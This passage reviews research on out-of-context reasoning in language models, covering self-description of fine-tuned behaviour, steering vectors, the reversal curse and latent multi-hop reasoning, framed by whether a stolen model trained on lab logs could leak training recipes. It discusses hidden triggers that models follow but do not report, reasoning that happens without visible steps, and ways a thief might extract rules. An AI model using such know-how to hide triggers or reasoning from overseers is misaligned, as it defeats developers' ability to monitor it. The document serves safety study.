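Random preference weights rule out guessing, but they don't show how the model produces an accurate report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training on risky choices could make a model take risks and separately lead it to store the fact "I am risk-seeking", much as it stores the capital of France. If the model then stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking. They call this causal bypassing because the accurate report doesn't depend on the process it describes.

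Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard, under which a model's report about itself must be more accurate than the report another model could give about it from the same external information. It is unclear whether models meet such standards, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected.

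Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the question of recipes. Even if the model is recalling a stored fact about Macbeth's taste in condos, it inferred that fact from 50 choices and put it into numbers. Someone who wants the rule won't care whether the model consulted its own decision process to produce it. The mechanism does matter to a developer who wants to remove a secret rule. If the description is stored separately from the decision process, a model trained to stop following the rule could still state it when asked.

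Atkinson and colleagues have some evidence on this point from 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but one was a good reporter and the other a bad one. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the fine-tuned additions contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in good reporters and 0.08 in bad ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than bad ones to recover a given share of the full effect.

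This suggests that an accurate report often draws on the same learned preferences as the choice, rather than on a separate stored fact. But the scores of models that report accurately overlap with the scores of models that don't, so the method can't certify any one model, and some accurate reports may come from stored descriptions.

### Recognising a pattern from its description

In all these experiments, the model had to describe something it had learned only from examples. Sometimes the training data already contains a suitable description, and the model only has to recognise that it fits. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. For example, we might infer from a wet lawn that it rained, but if the day is dry and there is a sprinkler, we would infer that the sprinkler was on. Experiment logs would offer many chances for abduction, because the public literature contains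 names and descriptions of thousands of techniques, and a model might recognise one of them from the pattern of results.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three invented chatbots. Pangolin, from *Taken out of context*, speaks German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of the behaviour. Then they put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

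After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, though it gave that name 49% of the time before seeing any examples. It couldn't identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to name Axolotl. GPT-4o mini couldn't identify any of the three. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so part of the difficulty was connecting the behaviour to the name.

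The researchers also tried a version closer to training on logs, with the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned the models in seven rounds of 50 replies, and the share of words beginning with a vowel grew from round to round. GPT-4o learned this faster if it had already been trained on the descriptions. About half of its words began with a vowel after four rounds, compared with seven rounds without the descriptions. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked after the second round and by the sixth had fallen below its starting level. The model may have been forgetting its earlier training. If a laboratory trained a model on public papers and then on its own logs, the model might likewise get better at a practice while becoming less likely to name it.

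The label can also be something other than a chatbot's name. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model learned to answer with nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even on subjects other than birds. Each outdated name is a small hint about the date. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, produced a similar persona in several open models using ordinary-looking data. However, they had searched for data with that effect, and the effect was often modest and didn't always recur on retraining.

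Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tried a similar step without success. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their political answers, but in much the same way and with no clear lean in either direction. When asked to explain unusual answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. For example, after rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

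The models may have noticed the region without drawing any political conclusion from it. Terry asked only about politics, so the experiment can't show whether this happened. Asking what the teams had in common would have tested what the models had inferred.

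## Where is the inferred rule stored, and why can the model put it into words?

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances to City 50337, training it only to produce the right numbers. No document contained the sentence "City 50337 is Paris", so the training didn't directly teach the model to say it. The model could have predicted the distances equally well from a stored latitude and longitude, with no link to the word "Paris". Many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, and it is unclear why training so often finds one that also lets the model name the city.

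The best explanation so far is that fine-tuning mostly reuses concepts that the model learned in pretraining and can already talk about. The evidence for this is fairly good for simple rules but thin for the kind of rule that makes up a research recipe.

### Adding one direction

While a language model processes a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer of the network updates the list. These numbers are the model's internal state. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the state at a chosen layer:

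$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The state is $h$, the steering vector is $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the vector's strength. The vector stays the same whatever the text is about, so it always moves the state in the same direction. If the model represents caution by that direction, the model becomes more cautious about everything.

Wang and colleagues reran the Locations and Functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning often does little more than this. They put an adapter in one layer and recorded the vector it added to the state at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet before Trafalgar. Then they compared all the pairs of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Almost every pair scored close to 1 or −1. The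 adapter had room for 64 independent directions but used essentially one, even on the unrelated passage.

The sign matters, however, because an adapter could push the state forwards at one word and backwards at the next, which a fixed vector can't do. The researchers therefore extracted the direction, removed the adapter and added the vector at a constant strength. The original model could then answer questions about the function 3x + 2, though less reliably than with the adapter. The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the adapters on the Locations, Functions and risky-choice tasks.

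They hypothesize that the original model already represents concepts such as Paris, and that many parts of the network use the same representation, whether to estimate a distance from Paris, recall a French dish or name the capital of France. Training on distances moves the state for "City 50337" towards this representation because that improves the distance estimates. This also makes the other information the model has about Paris available, including its name. On this account, the model doesn't have to learn separately how to state the rule.

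The change can be very small. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated their experiments on self-description with an adapter in a single layer that could only add multiples of one vector. The models described their risk-taking and insecure code as well as they had with much larger adapters in every layer. Their scores on the word game fell by 6 percentage points for "ring" and 12 for "spring", which the researchers think is because the game is more complex. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly at right angles to each other, which fits the finding that neither could replace the other.

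### Giving a new word an old meaning

A model with an adapter has new weights in its layers, so it might have learned something about how to describe the rule. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by adding an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and training only the list of numbers that represents the word. Each training prompt asked for the kind of answer named by the new word, and all the training answers shared some property, such as being wrong, flattering or one sentence long.

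The model could then describe the word, although it had seen only examples. For instance, when asked what characterised the answers, the version trained on wrong answers wrote of "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers changed only the meaning of one word, so the model must already have been able to describe the property.

To test whether a plausible description of the new word was accurate, Hewitt and colleagues put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how the answers changed. Across seven properties, the new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers. A long description closed 83%, but another model wrote it by condensing Gemma's replies to twelve questions. The first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

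Some of the synonyms made no sense to people but still worked. The version trained on one-sentence answers gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked the ordinary Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A thief who asked a stolen model for its recipe might get something equally strange, but could test it the same way, by putting the stated rule in a prompt and checking whether the model's choices changed as expected.

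In the Locations and Functions tasks, Wang and colleagues likewise added their trained vectors only at the code name, so the vectors gave an unfamiliar name a familiar meaning. They did not study Mixture of Functions, so it is unclear how well their explanation extends to rules without a name, such as the halving rule.

### Results that a single vector does not explain

If fine-tuning simply pointed the code name at an existing concept, you could find the steering vector without training by subtracting the model's state for the code name from its state for "London". Wang and colleagues tried this, and the resulting vector steers the model well in early layers. But the vectors they found by training pointed in very different directions from it, and training again from a different random start gave yet another vector.

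Vectors that look different may have the same effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors that affect whether a model refuses a request. Vectors from different methods acted through interchangeable parts of the network. The researchers could also remove 85% to 96% of a vector's entries and keep most of its effect. If so few entries matter, two vectors could agree on those and differ almost everywhere else. This might explain the results for cities and functions, but the experiments on refusal can't confirm it.

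The learned vectors are also hard to read. One way to interpret them is to find the words in the model's vocabulary with the most similar vectors. For a model trained to make safe choices, the ten closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", along with "clarinet". For the model trained on distances to Tokyo, the closest were unrelated words and fragments such as "engender", "teger" and "arrer". A developer inspecting this vector would find no sign of Tokyo, so an unreadable vector isn't evidence that the model can't name what it has learned.

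The most important result for recipes involves a conditional rule. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks if the prompt contained a certain trigger and to play safe otherwise. It learned to do this almost perfectly, even on new examples, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results when they introduced this task, so the failure may be specific to the model or the training method. Still, many lines of a recipe are conditional in the same way, and a model might follow the condition in its predictions but leave it out when it states the rule.

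Surprisingly, a single fixed vector was enough to produce this conditional behaviour. The vector probably works through attention, the part of the network that lets one word draw on information from earlier words. It seems to change what attention searches for earlier in the prompt, so that the trigger has an effect when it is present. When the researchers restored the original model's search in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. If this explanation is right, the condition exists only as a change in the search, and the model may have no familiar concept for describing it.

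### Why training prefers a shared pattern

Fine-tuning could also fit the training documents by memorising each one separately. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out a mathematical reason why fine-tuning a very small network reuses a shared pattern instead.

Suppose the training documents say that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. They don't say which language Raul speaks. To answer that Raul speaks French, a model has to infer the link between the city and the language from people like Alice and apply it to him.

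The network has one layer of attention and two tables of weights, or matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ picks out information from each input word, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns this information into scores for the possible answers. Their product, $W = W_O W_V^\top$, has a row for each answer and a column for each input word. If the network pays equal attention to the person $s$ and the relation $r$ (such as "speaks"), the score of answer $a$ is

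$$f(a \mid s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).$$

The second term is the same for everyone, so Raul's own column has to favour French over the other languages.

Huang and colleagues trained one version of the network with two separate matrices and another with a single matrix in place of their product. Both versions can represent the same functions. The data covered 80 people and 20 pairs of facts, such as Paris and French, with four people to each pair. The training data included the second fact for only one person in each group of four. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gave the right answers for the other 60 people.

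The difference comes from gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting the weights. Many settings of the weights fit the data, and gradient descent tends towards ones that are small in a particular sense. With a single matrix, it minimises the Frobenius norm. With two, it minimises the nuclear norm:

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots$$

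The numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the independent patterns that add up to the matrix. Minimising the nuclear norm favours low-rank solutions, which have few patterns.

A simplified example shows how this fills in Raul's language. Take the rows for Paris and French and the columns for Alice and Raul, and write $x$ for the missing entry:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|M\|_F = \sqrt{3 + x^2}, \qquad \|M\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|x - 1|}.$$

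The Frobenius norm is smallest at $x = 0$, which leaves Raul without a language. The nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 1$, where Raul's column equals Alice's, so one pattern covers both people.

For the actual network, Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far the right answer's score exceeds those of the wrong answers. Suppose that, for each city, the training data gives the language of $m_{\text{train}}$ people and omits it for $m_{\text{test}}$ people. Under some technical conditions, the lead for the second group is at least

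$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}} / m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

With one person in the first group and three in the second, this comes to about 0.58. In the single-matrix version, all the languages tie. One complete example per city is therefore enough for the two-matrix version to infer the link.

### Sound rules and accidents

This argument applies whether or not the link is real. If Alice lives in Paris and programs in Java, the same network will infer that Raul programs in Java too. Huang and colleagues see this as a source of both sound inference and hallucination, in which a model states a falsehood as fact.

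They tested this on five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using training data that described invented people and gave both facts for a fifth of them. For real cities and their languages, the models almost always ranked the right language first. The models also learned many arbitrary pairs. After training on made-up links between sports and music, they ranked the assigned answer on average between 0.17 and 1.28 places from the top of a list of ten. But existing knowledge sometimes interfered. When the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, Qwen2 7B ranked the assigned language 4.55 places from the top on average, about the same as in a random order.

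Suppose a laboratory tried a new optimiser only in runs that also used cleaner data. A model trained on the logs might state that the optimiser lowers the loss when the cleaner data caused the improvement. Someone trying to steal the recipe couldn't tell from the answer whether the optimiser helped or only appeared to because of how the laboratory scheduled its runs.

The theory explains why training extracts a shared pattern, but not why a model can describe it. The small network can apply the link between Paris and French to Raul, but it outputs only one answer and cannot state the link. The proof for the two-matrix version also assumes that attention stays fixed.

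Some evidence suggests the theory is relevant to larger models. In their study of refusal, Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors work mainly through the output and value matrices. When they prevented the vectors from changing which words the model attended to, performance fell by only 8.83%. The steering vector and the low-rank pattern could therefore be two descriptions of the same process, although the trigger experiment shows that steering vectors can also work by changing attention.

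### Facts a model can build on

If fine-tuning reuses existing concepts, the way a model represents them beforehand should affect what it can learn. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by relabelling facts that models already knew. For the relation between places and continents, for example, they replaced each continent with a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on statements that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel shows a crab, and asked about the emblem of Munich. The training never mentioned continents, so a model could only get Munich right by using what it already knew.

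The researchers did this with 70 relations and 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but performance on new subjects, such as places or companies, varied greatly between relations.

To explain the variation, the researchers measured how easily each relation could be read from the model before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal state at the subject's name, reduced it to 16 numbers, and trained a simple classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent. They then tested the classifier on subjects it had not been trained on. They call a relation linearly readable if the classifier succeeds, because it can only use weighted sums of the 16 numbers.

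Within each model, the correlation between a relation's linear readability before fine-tuning and its accuracy on new subjects afterwards was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled jointly for how well the model knew the relation's facts, how many possible answers and training examples the relation had, and how often its subjects appeared in pretraining text. The correlation also hardly changed when they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, though they tried this on only one model.

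How well a model could recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for linear readability. Mehri and Schütze call facts inert if a model can recall them but can't build on them. Similarly, a model might be able to answer exam questions about optimisers but not use that knowledge to find a pattern in experiment logs.

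The models' mistakes also support this. If a model gave Munich the zebra, the researchers translated this back into "Asia" and checked whether the classifier had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three answers included the wrong answer for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors. The original model's top three included it for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So fine-tuning probably builds on the structure that the classifier picks up, although most of the errors remain unexplained.

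This fits well with the idea of a steering vector, because a relation is linearly readable when its answers correspond to directions in the model's internal state. But Mehri and Schütze did not alter a relation's readability, so they showed a strong correlation and not a cause. They also tested predictions about new subjects and never asked the models what determined the animal.

### Known concepts and new ones

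These results suggest that a rule made of concepts from pretraining should be easier for a model to state than one that needs a new concept, but none of the experiments compared the two cases directly.

The halving rule belongs to the first kind. Any model trained on the machine learning literature has concepts of learning rate, width and halving, though it still has to combine them correctly. For an example of the second kind, suppose a laboratory's runs become unstable whenever a certain combination of five measurements exceeds a threshold, and nobody outside the laboratory has noticed or named this combination. A model trained on the logs might learn to predict the unstable runs. To explain its predictions, it would have to construct a definition, because it would have no existing concept to use.

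If the inference is right, many trade secrets would be in the more exposed group, because a trade secret is often knowledge of which familiar technique works at which scale, and every part of such a rule already has a name.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Park trained small networks on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Although distances to a few known cities are enough to fix a city's position, a network fine-tuned on distances to the invented cities could use those cities only in questions about distance. Training on angles helped with all the other tasks. In *Connecting the Dots*, where the model already knew the hidden city, distances and directions were enough to identify it. The comparison is loose because Park's networks were not general language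 models, but it suggests that some kinds of record are much better than others for teaching a model something new.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can also teach a model new concepts. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones, and that it needs fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that has no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only examples in the prompt. Neither result shows that a model can explain a new feature it has learned to use.

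Familiar concepts are not sufficient either, as GPT-3.5's failure to define x + 5 shows.

A better test would use two sets of logs, one governed by a familiar quantity and the other by an invented one, with enough documents for the model to predict both equally well. If the model could define the invented quantity as accurately as the familiar one, the inference would be wrong. An easier check, using Mehri and Schütze's set-up, would be to ask each fine-tuned model what the subjects with the same animal have in common. If the models answered no better for linearly readable relations than for the others, that would also count against the inference.

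## When does the inference fail, and does reasoning before answering help?

Even if a model has a concept for every part of a rule, it may learn the rule in one form and be unable to use it in another. Experiment logs can cause this problem because they go from settings to results. An entry might record that a learning rate of 0.001 gave a loss of 2.79, but someone looking for the recipe would start from the result and ask which learning rate gives the lowest loss.

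### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was but not name the first woman in space.

"The Reversal Curse" tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training documents put the description before the name, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent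 only 33% of the time. Models don't have this difficulty when the fact is in the prompt.

One remedy is to train on both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the word order of the training text but kept names intact, which made models far better at reversals. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a related remedy, training models to fill in hidden words. They found little sign that a model trained this way stores a fact once and can use it in both directions. It seems to store two separate entries, and it can give a name in the reverse direction only if training made it predict that name.

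The reversal curse is much weaker in recent models, at least for well-documented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the key word. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

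A fact from Wikipedia probably appears in both orders somewhere on the internet, so these results don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. A laboratory's logs may follow one template throughout and so give each fact in only one order.

### Comparisons that nobody made

Logs also contain many comparisons. One sweep might show that optimiser A beats optimiser B, and another that B beats C, which suggests that A beats C even though nobody has compared them. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can draw such conclusions from facts they have seen only in training. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they trained only the representations of invented words, using two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The training documents were yes-or-no questions about whether one item was smaller than,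 equal to or part of another. The models had to answer the test questions without a chain of thought.

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), gives detailed results. In the simplest set-up, the researchers trained the models only on neighbouring items, each smaller than the next. Llama 3 then answered at least 97% of questions about more distant pairs correctly, but the correct answer to these questions was always yes, and the model had learned to say yes to almost everything. When the researchers swapped the items in neighbouring pairs, it was right 1% of the time.

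They then added more varied examples, including many with the answer "no". The table shows Llama 3's accuracy by the number of steps between the two items. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Relation | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than | 61% | 55% | 61% | 90% |
| Equal to | 57% | 55% | 45% | not tested |
| Part of | 66% | 63% | 68% | not tested |

As the number of steps grew, accuracy fell for equality, as expected, but rose for order. The likely reason is that training had arranged the invented words by size, in a pattern much like the one Llama 3 uses for ordinary numbers. If each item's position is slightly off, the model will confuse neighbours but can still tell the first item from the tenth. People show the same effect when they compare numbers.

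If the model had worked through the chain of comparisons when it got the question, nine steps should have been harder than two. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training. Their conclusion is convincing for order, though the extra examples included statements that later items are not smaller than earlier ones, so the model could have learned which items tend to be larger without linking the neighbouring pairs.

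The models mostly did better than chance but were not reliable on any single question. Asking the same question in several ways was enough to extract the right answer, and someone with stolen weights can ask as often as they like.

Shaki and colleagues also found that Llama 3 often recognised that B equals A after training on "A equals B". They attribute the Reversal Curse to the ambiguity of the word "is". The multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: a yes-or-no question already contains both items, so the model doesn't have to produce either.

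### Joining two facts in one step

In late 2024, the evidence suggested that models could barely combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked them which city Russ's spouse was born in. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to Hay, then from Hay to Showing.

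The training data included 450 such chains, each with its two-hop question and answer. For 243 other chains, the models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they used a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried to make Llama 3 store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in order, but this didn't help either.

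The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, after training on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, although it could recall about 65% of the second facts.

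Greenblatt's measurements in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published about a year later, show how much the limit has moved for facts from pretraining:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The progress isn't uniform. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt had to write the start of its answers and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

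In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle with such questions by 2026. One of Gao's examples asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is lead, element 82. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time.

Greenblatt got the best scores by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. So a model can get some of the benefit of reasoning without writing the reasoning out, and developers can't assume they will see every step of an inference in the text.

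### Why fine-tuned facts are harder to use

The tests by Balesni and colleagues and by Greenblatt differ in how familiar the facts were to the models, as well as in the age of the models. Greenblatt asked about elements, Oscar winners and other things that appear constantly in pretraining data. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its logs is adding new facts, which is closer to the case of Russ and Hay.

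Balesni and colleagues suspect that the two facts use different representations of the linking item. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay requires the model to produce the word "Hay", while looking up where Hay was born requires Hay as an input. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives good evidence for a version of this idea. Shi taught three small models new facts about people, such as a change of citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who is head of state of the person's country. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions. In the middle layers, where the model looks up the second fact, its internal state was usually still closer to the old country than to the new one.

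When Shi replaced that state with the model's ordinary representation of the new country, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 54%. Shi also trained models to store new facts in this form from the start. Qwen2.5 7B then answered 71% of the two-hop questions, compared with 54% for the same chains with the original facts. The failure therefore depends partly on the training method, and a laboratory that adopted a better method might also make its model better at combining secrets.

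Pretraining alone doesn't always make facts usable either. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the training text also stated combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best mixture of such text, the models answered 76% of new two-hop questions about these people. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, the score stayed at 1% or 2% whatever the researchers tried. They argue that a larger model would have the same problem, but their largest had 774 million weights, and Greenblatt's results make their claim doubtful.

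Size and training matter when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested how well models trained from scratch answered a question about three people's birth years. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. They had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated them.

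### Teaching a model to search its memory

A model that can't combine facts silently may be able to do so by writing out its reasoning. This works for well-known facts. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it correctly answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions, which included four-hop ones.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested it on facts that a model had learned only through fine-tuning. (Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering.) They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already reason at length, and trained it in three stages:

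1. They fine-tuned it on documents about invented categories, equivalent to "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" but with made-up words.
2. They fine-tuned it on a few examples of reasoning by another model, which recalled facts, questioned them and corrected its mistakes.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on 974 questions.

The test questions covered conclusions that no document stated. Some were syllogisms, which combine two facts. For example, if dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then dogs are warm-blooded. Others were reversals, which turn a fact around, as when "dogs are mammals" becomes "mammals include dogs". The researchers separated strict reversals, where the model can reach the answer only by turning the fact around, from non-strict ones, where it can also use other facts. They also tested categories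 that appeared as the subject of only one fact in training.

They compared this method with data augmentation, in which a model reads the whole dataset in its prompt and writes out further conclusions to train on. To make the comparison fair, they also used reinforcement learning with augmentation, but without written reasoning.

Reasoning was much better than augmentation wherever the model could reach the answer by combining several facts. On syllogisms, reasoning did about as well as a model with the entire dataset in its prompt. Augmentation was better on strict reversals, probably because the added documents contained the answers to some test questions.

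The researchers also included a second set of invented categories in the first stage only. On this set, augmentation was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while reasoning helped about as much as before. Augmentation added particular conclusions, much as the text about exposed people did in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues. Reinforcement learning taught the model a way to search its memory that it could use on other facts.

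This matters if a model is stolen, because a thief could use public facts to train it to search its memory better, without knowing any of the secret rules. However, the second set was quite similar to the first, with categories arranged in the same structure, so it is unclear how far the skill would carry over from public facts to experiment logs.

### Guessing names until one fits

Strict reversals remained difficult. The researchers also used the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, where a model has to name the person who fits a description. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. Reasoning before answering produced some correct answers, but far fewer than putting the facts in the prompt did.

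Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which the model has to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It can't go straight from the description to the name, so it thinks of a person, recalls what that person did and moves on if this doesn't match the description. It goes through 22 other people, including an architect, a hoverboard racer, explorers and artists, before it reaches Dominic Mullins and recognises the description. Along the way, it credits two people with the same series of mystery novels.

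The method fails if the model recalls a description incorrectly or never generates the right name as a candidate. The researchers made the second problem less likely by training the model to output random names from the dataset.

Guessing and checking should work well for some parts of a recipe. There are few enough plausible learning rates that a model could go through them and recall the loss for each. Guessing would be much less useful for finding a technique whose internal code name the model rarely generates unprompted. Someone who already had a list of code names could get around this by including them in the prompt.

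### Two ways to arrive at a rule

A model trained on logs could arrive at the halving rule in two ways. It might learn the rule during training, as Llama 3 seems to have learned the order of the invented items, and state it immediately when asked. Or it might memorize individual sweeps, then answer by writing out the best learning rate at each width and inferring the rule from them. Only the first is out-of-context reasoning as Evans defines it, though a thief would get the recipe either way.

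Inference at answer time may be the bigger risk for complicated rules, because training doesn't have to push the model to find the rule as long as the model remembers enough runs. A model could also look for exceptions by recalling runs where the rule failed, which might help with the conditional rules that Gemma followed but could not report. Inference at answer time also improves as general reasoning improves, so tests on models that must answer immediately will understate what newer models can do.

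The inference is most likely to fail at recall, because rare facts are harder to recall and most log entries would be rare. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones. Reasoning before answering helped more with the rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for the popular ones. Across the models built for reasoning, this step recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. Reasoning can't make up for runs that left no usable information in the weights.

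*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for why reasoning helps even with simple facts. The extra text gives the model more computation regardless of what it contains, as Greenblatt's counting did, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. For a model trained on logs, recalling one run from a sweep might similarly make neighbouring runs easier to recall.

Several experiments help to tell the two routes apart. In the tests by Balesni and colleagues, the same weights failed without a chain of thought and succeeded with one, so the model must have joined the facts while answering. The gains in the experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues also point to inference at answer time, because they were largest where a path through other remembered facts led to the answer. *Connecting the Dots* instead suggests inference during training, since GPT-3.5 could immediately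 state rules that it mostly failed to find when the documents were in its prompt.

Forbidding written reasoning is a less decisive test now than it was for GPT-3.5, because a newer model might recall and compare several runs silently. Letting the model reason and then editing what it wrote would be more informative. If you changed the best learning rate at width 1,024 from 0.002 to 0.003 and the model then stated a different rule, it was relying on the runs it had recalled. If it still said that the learning rate halves, it had probably learned the rule already, though possibly from the public literature. Testing an invented rule that contradicts common practice would exclude that source.

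## How much of a recipe do experiment logs determine?

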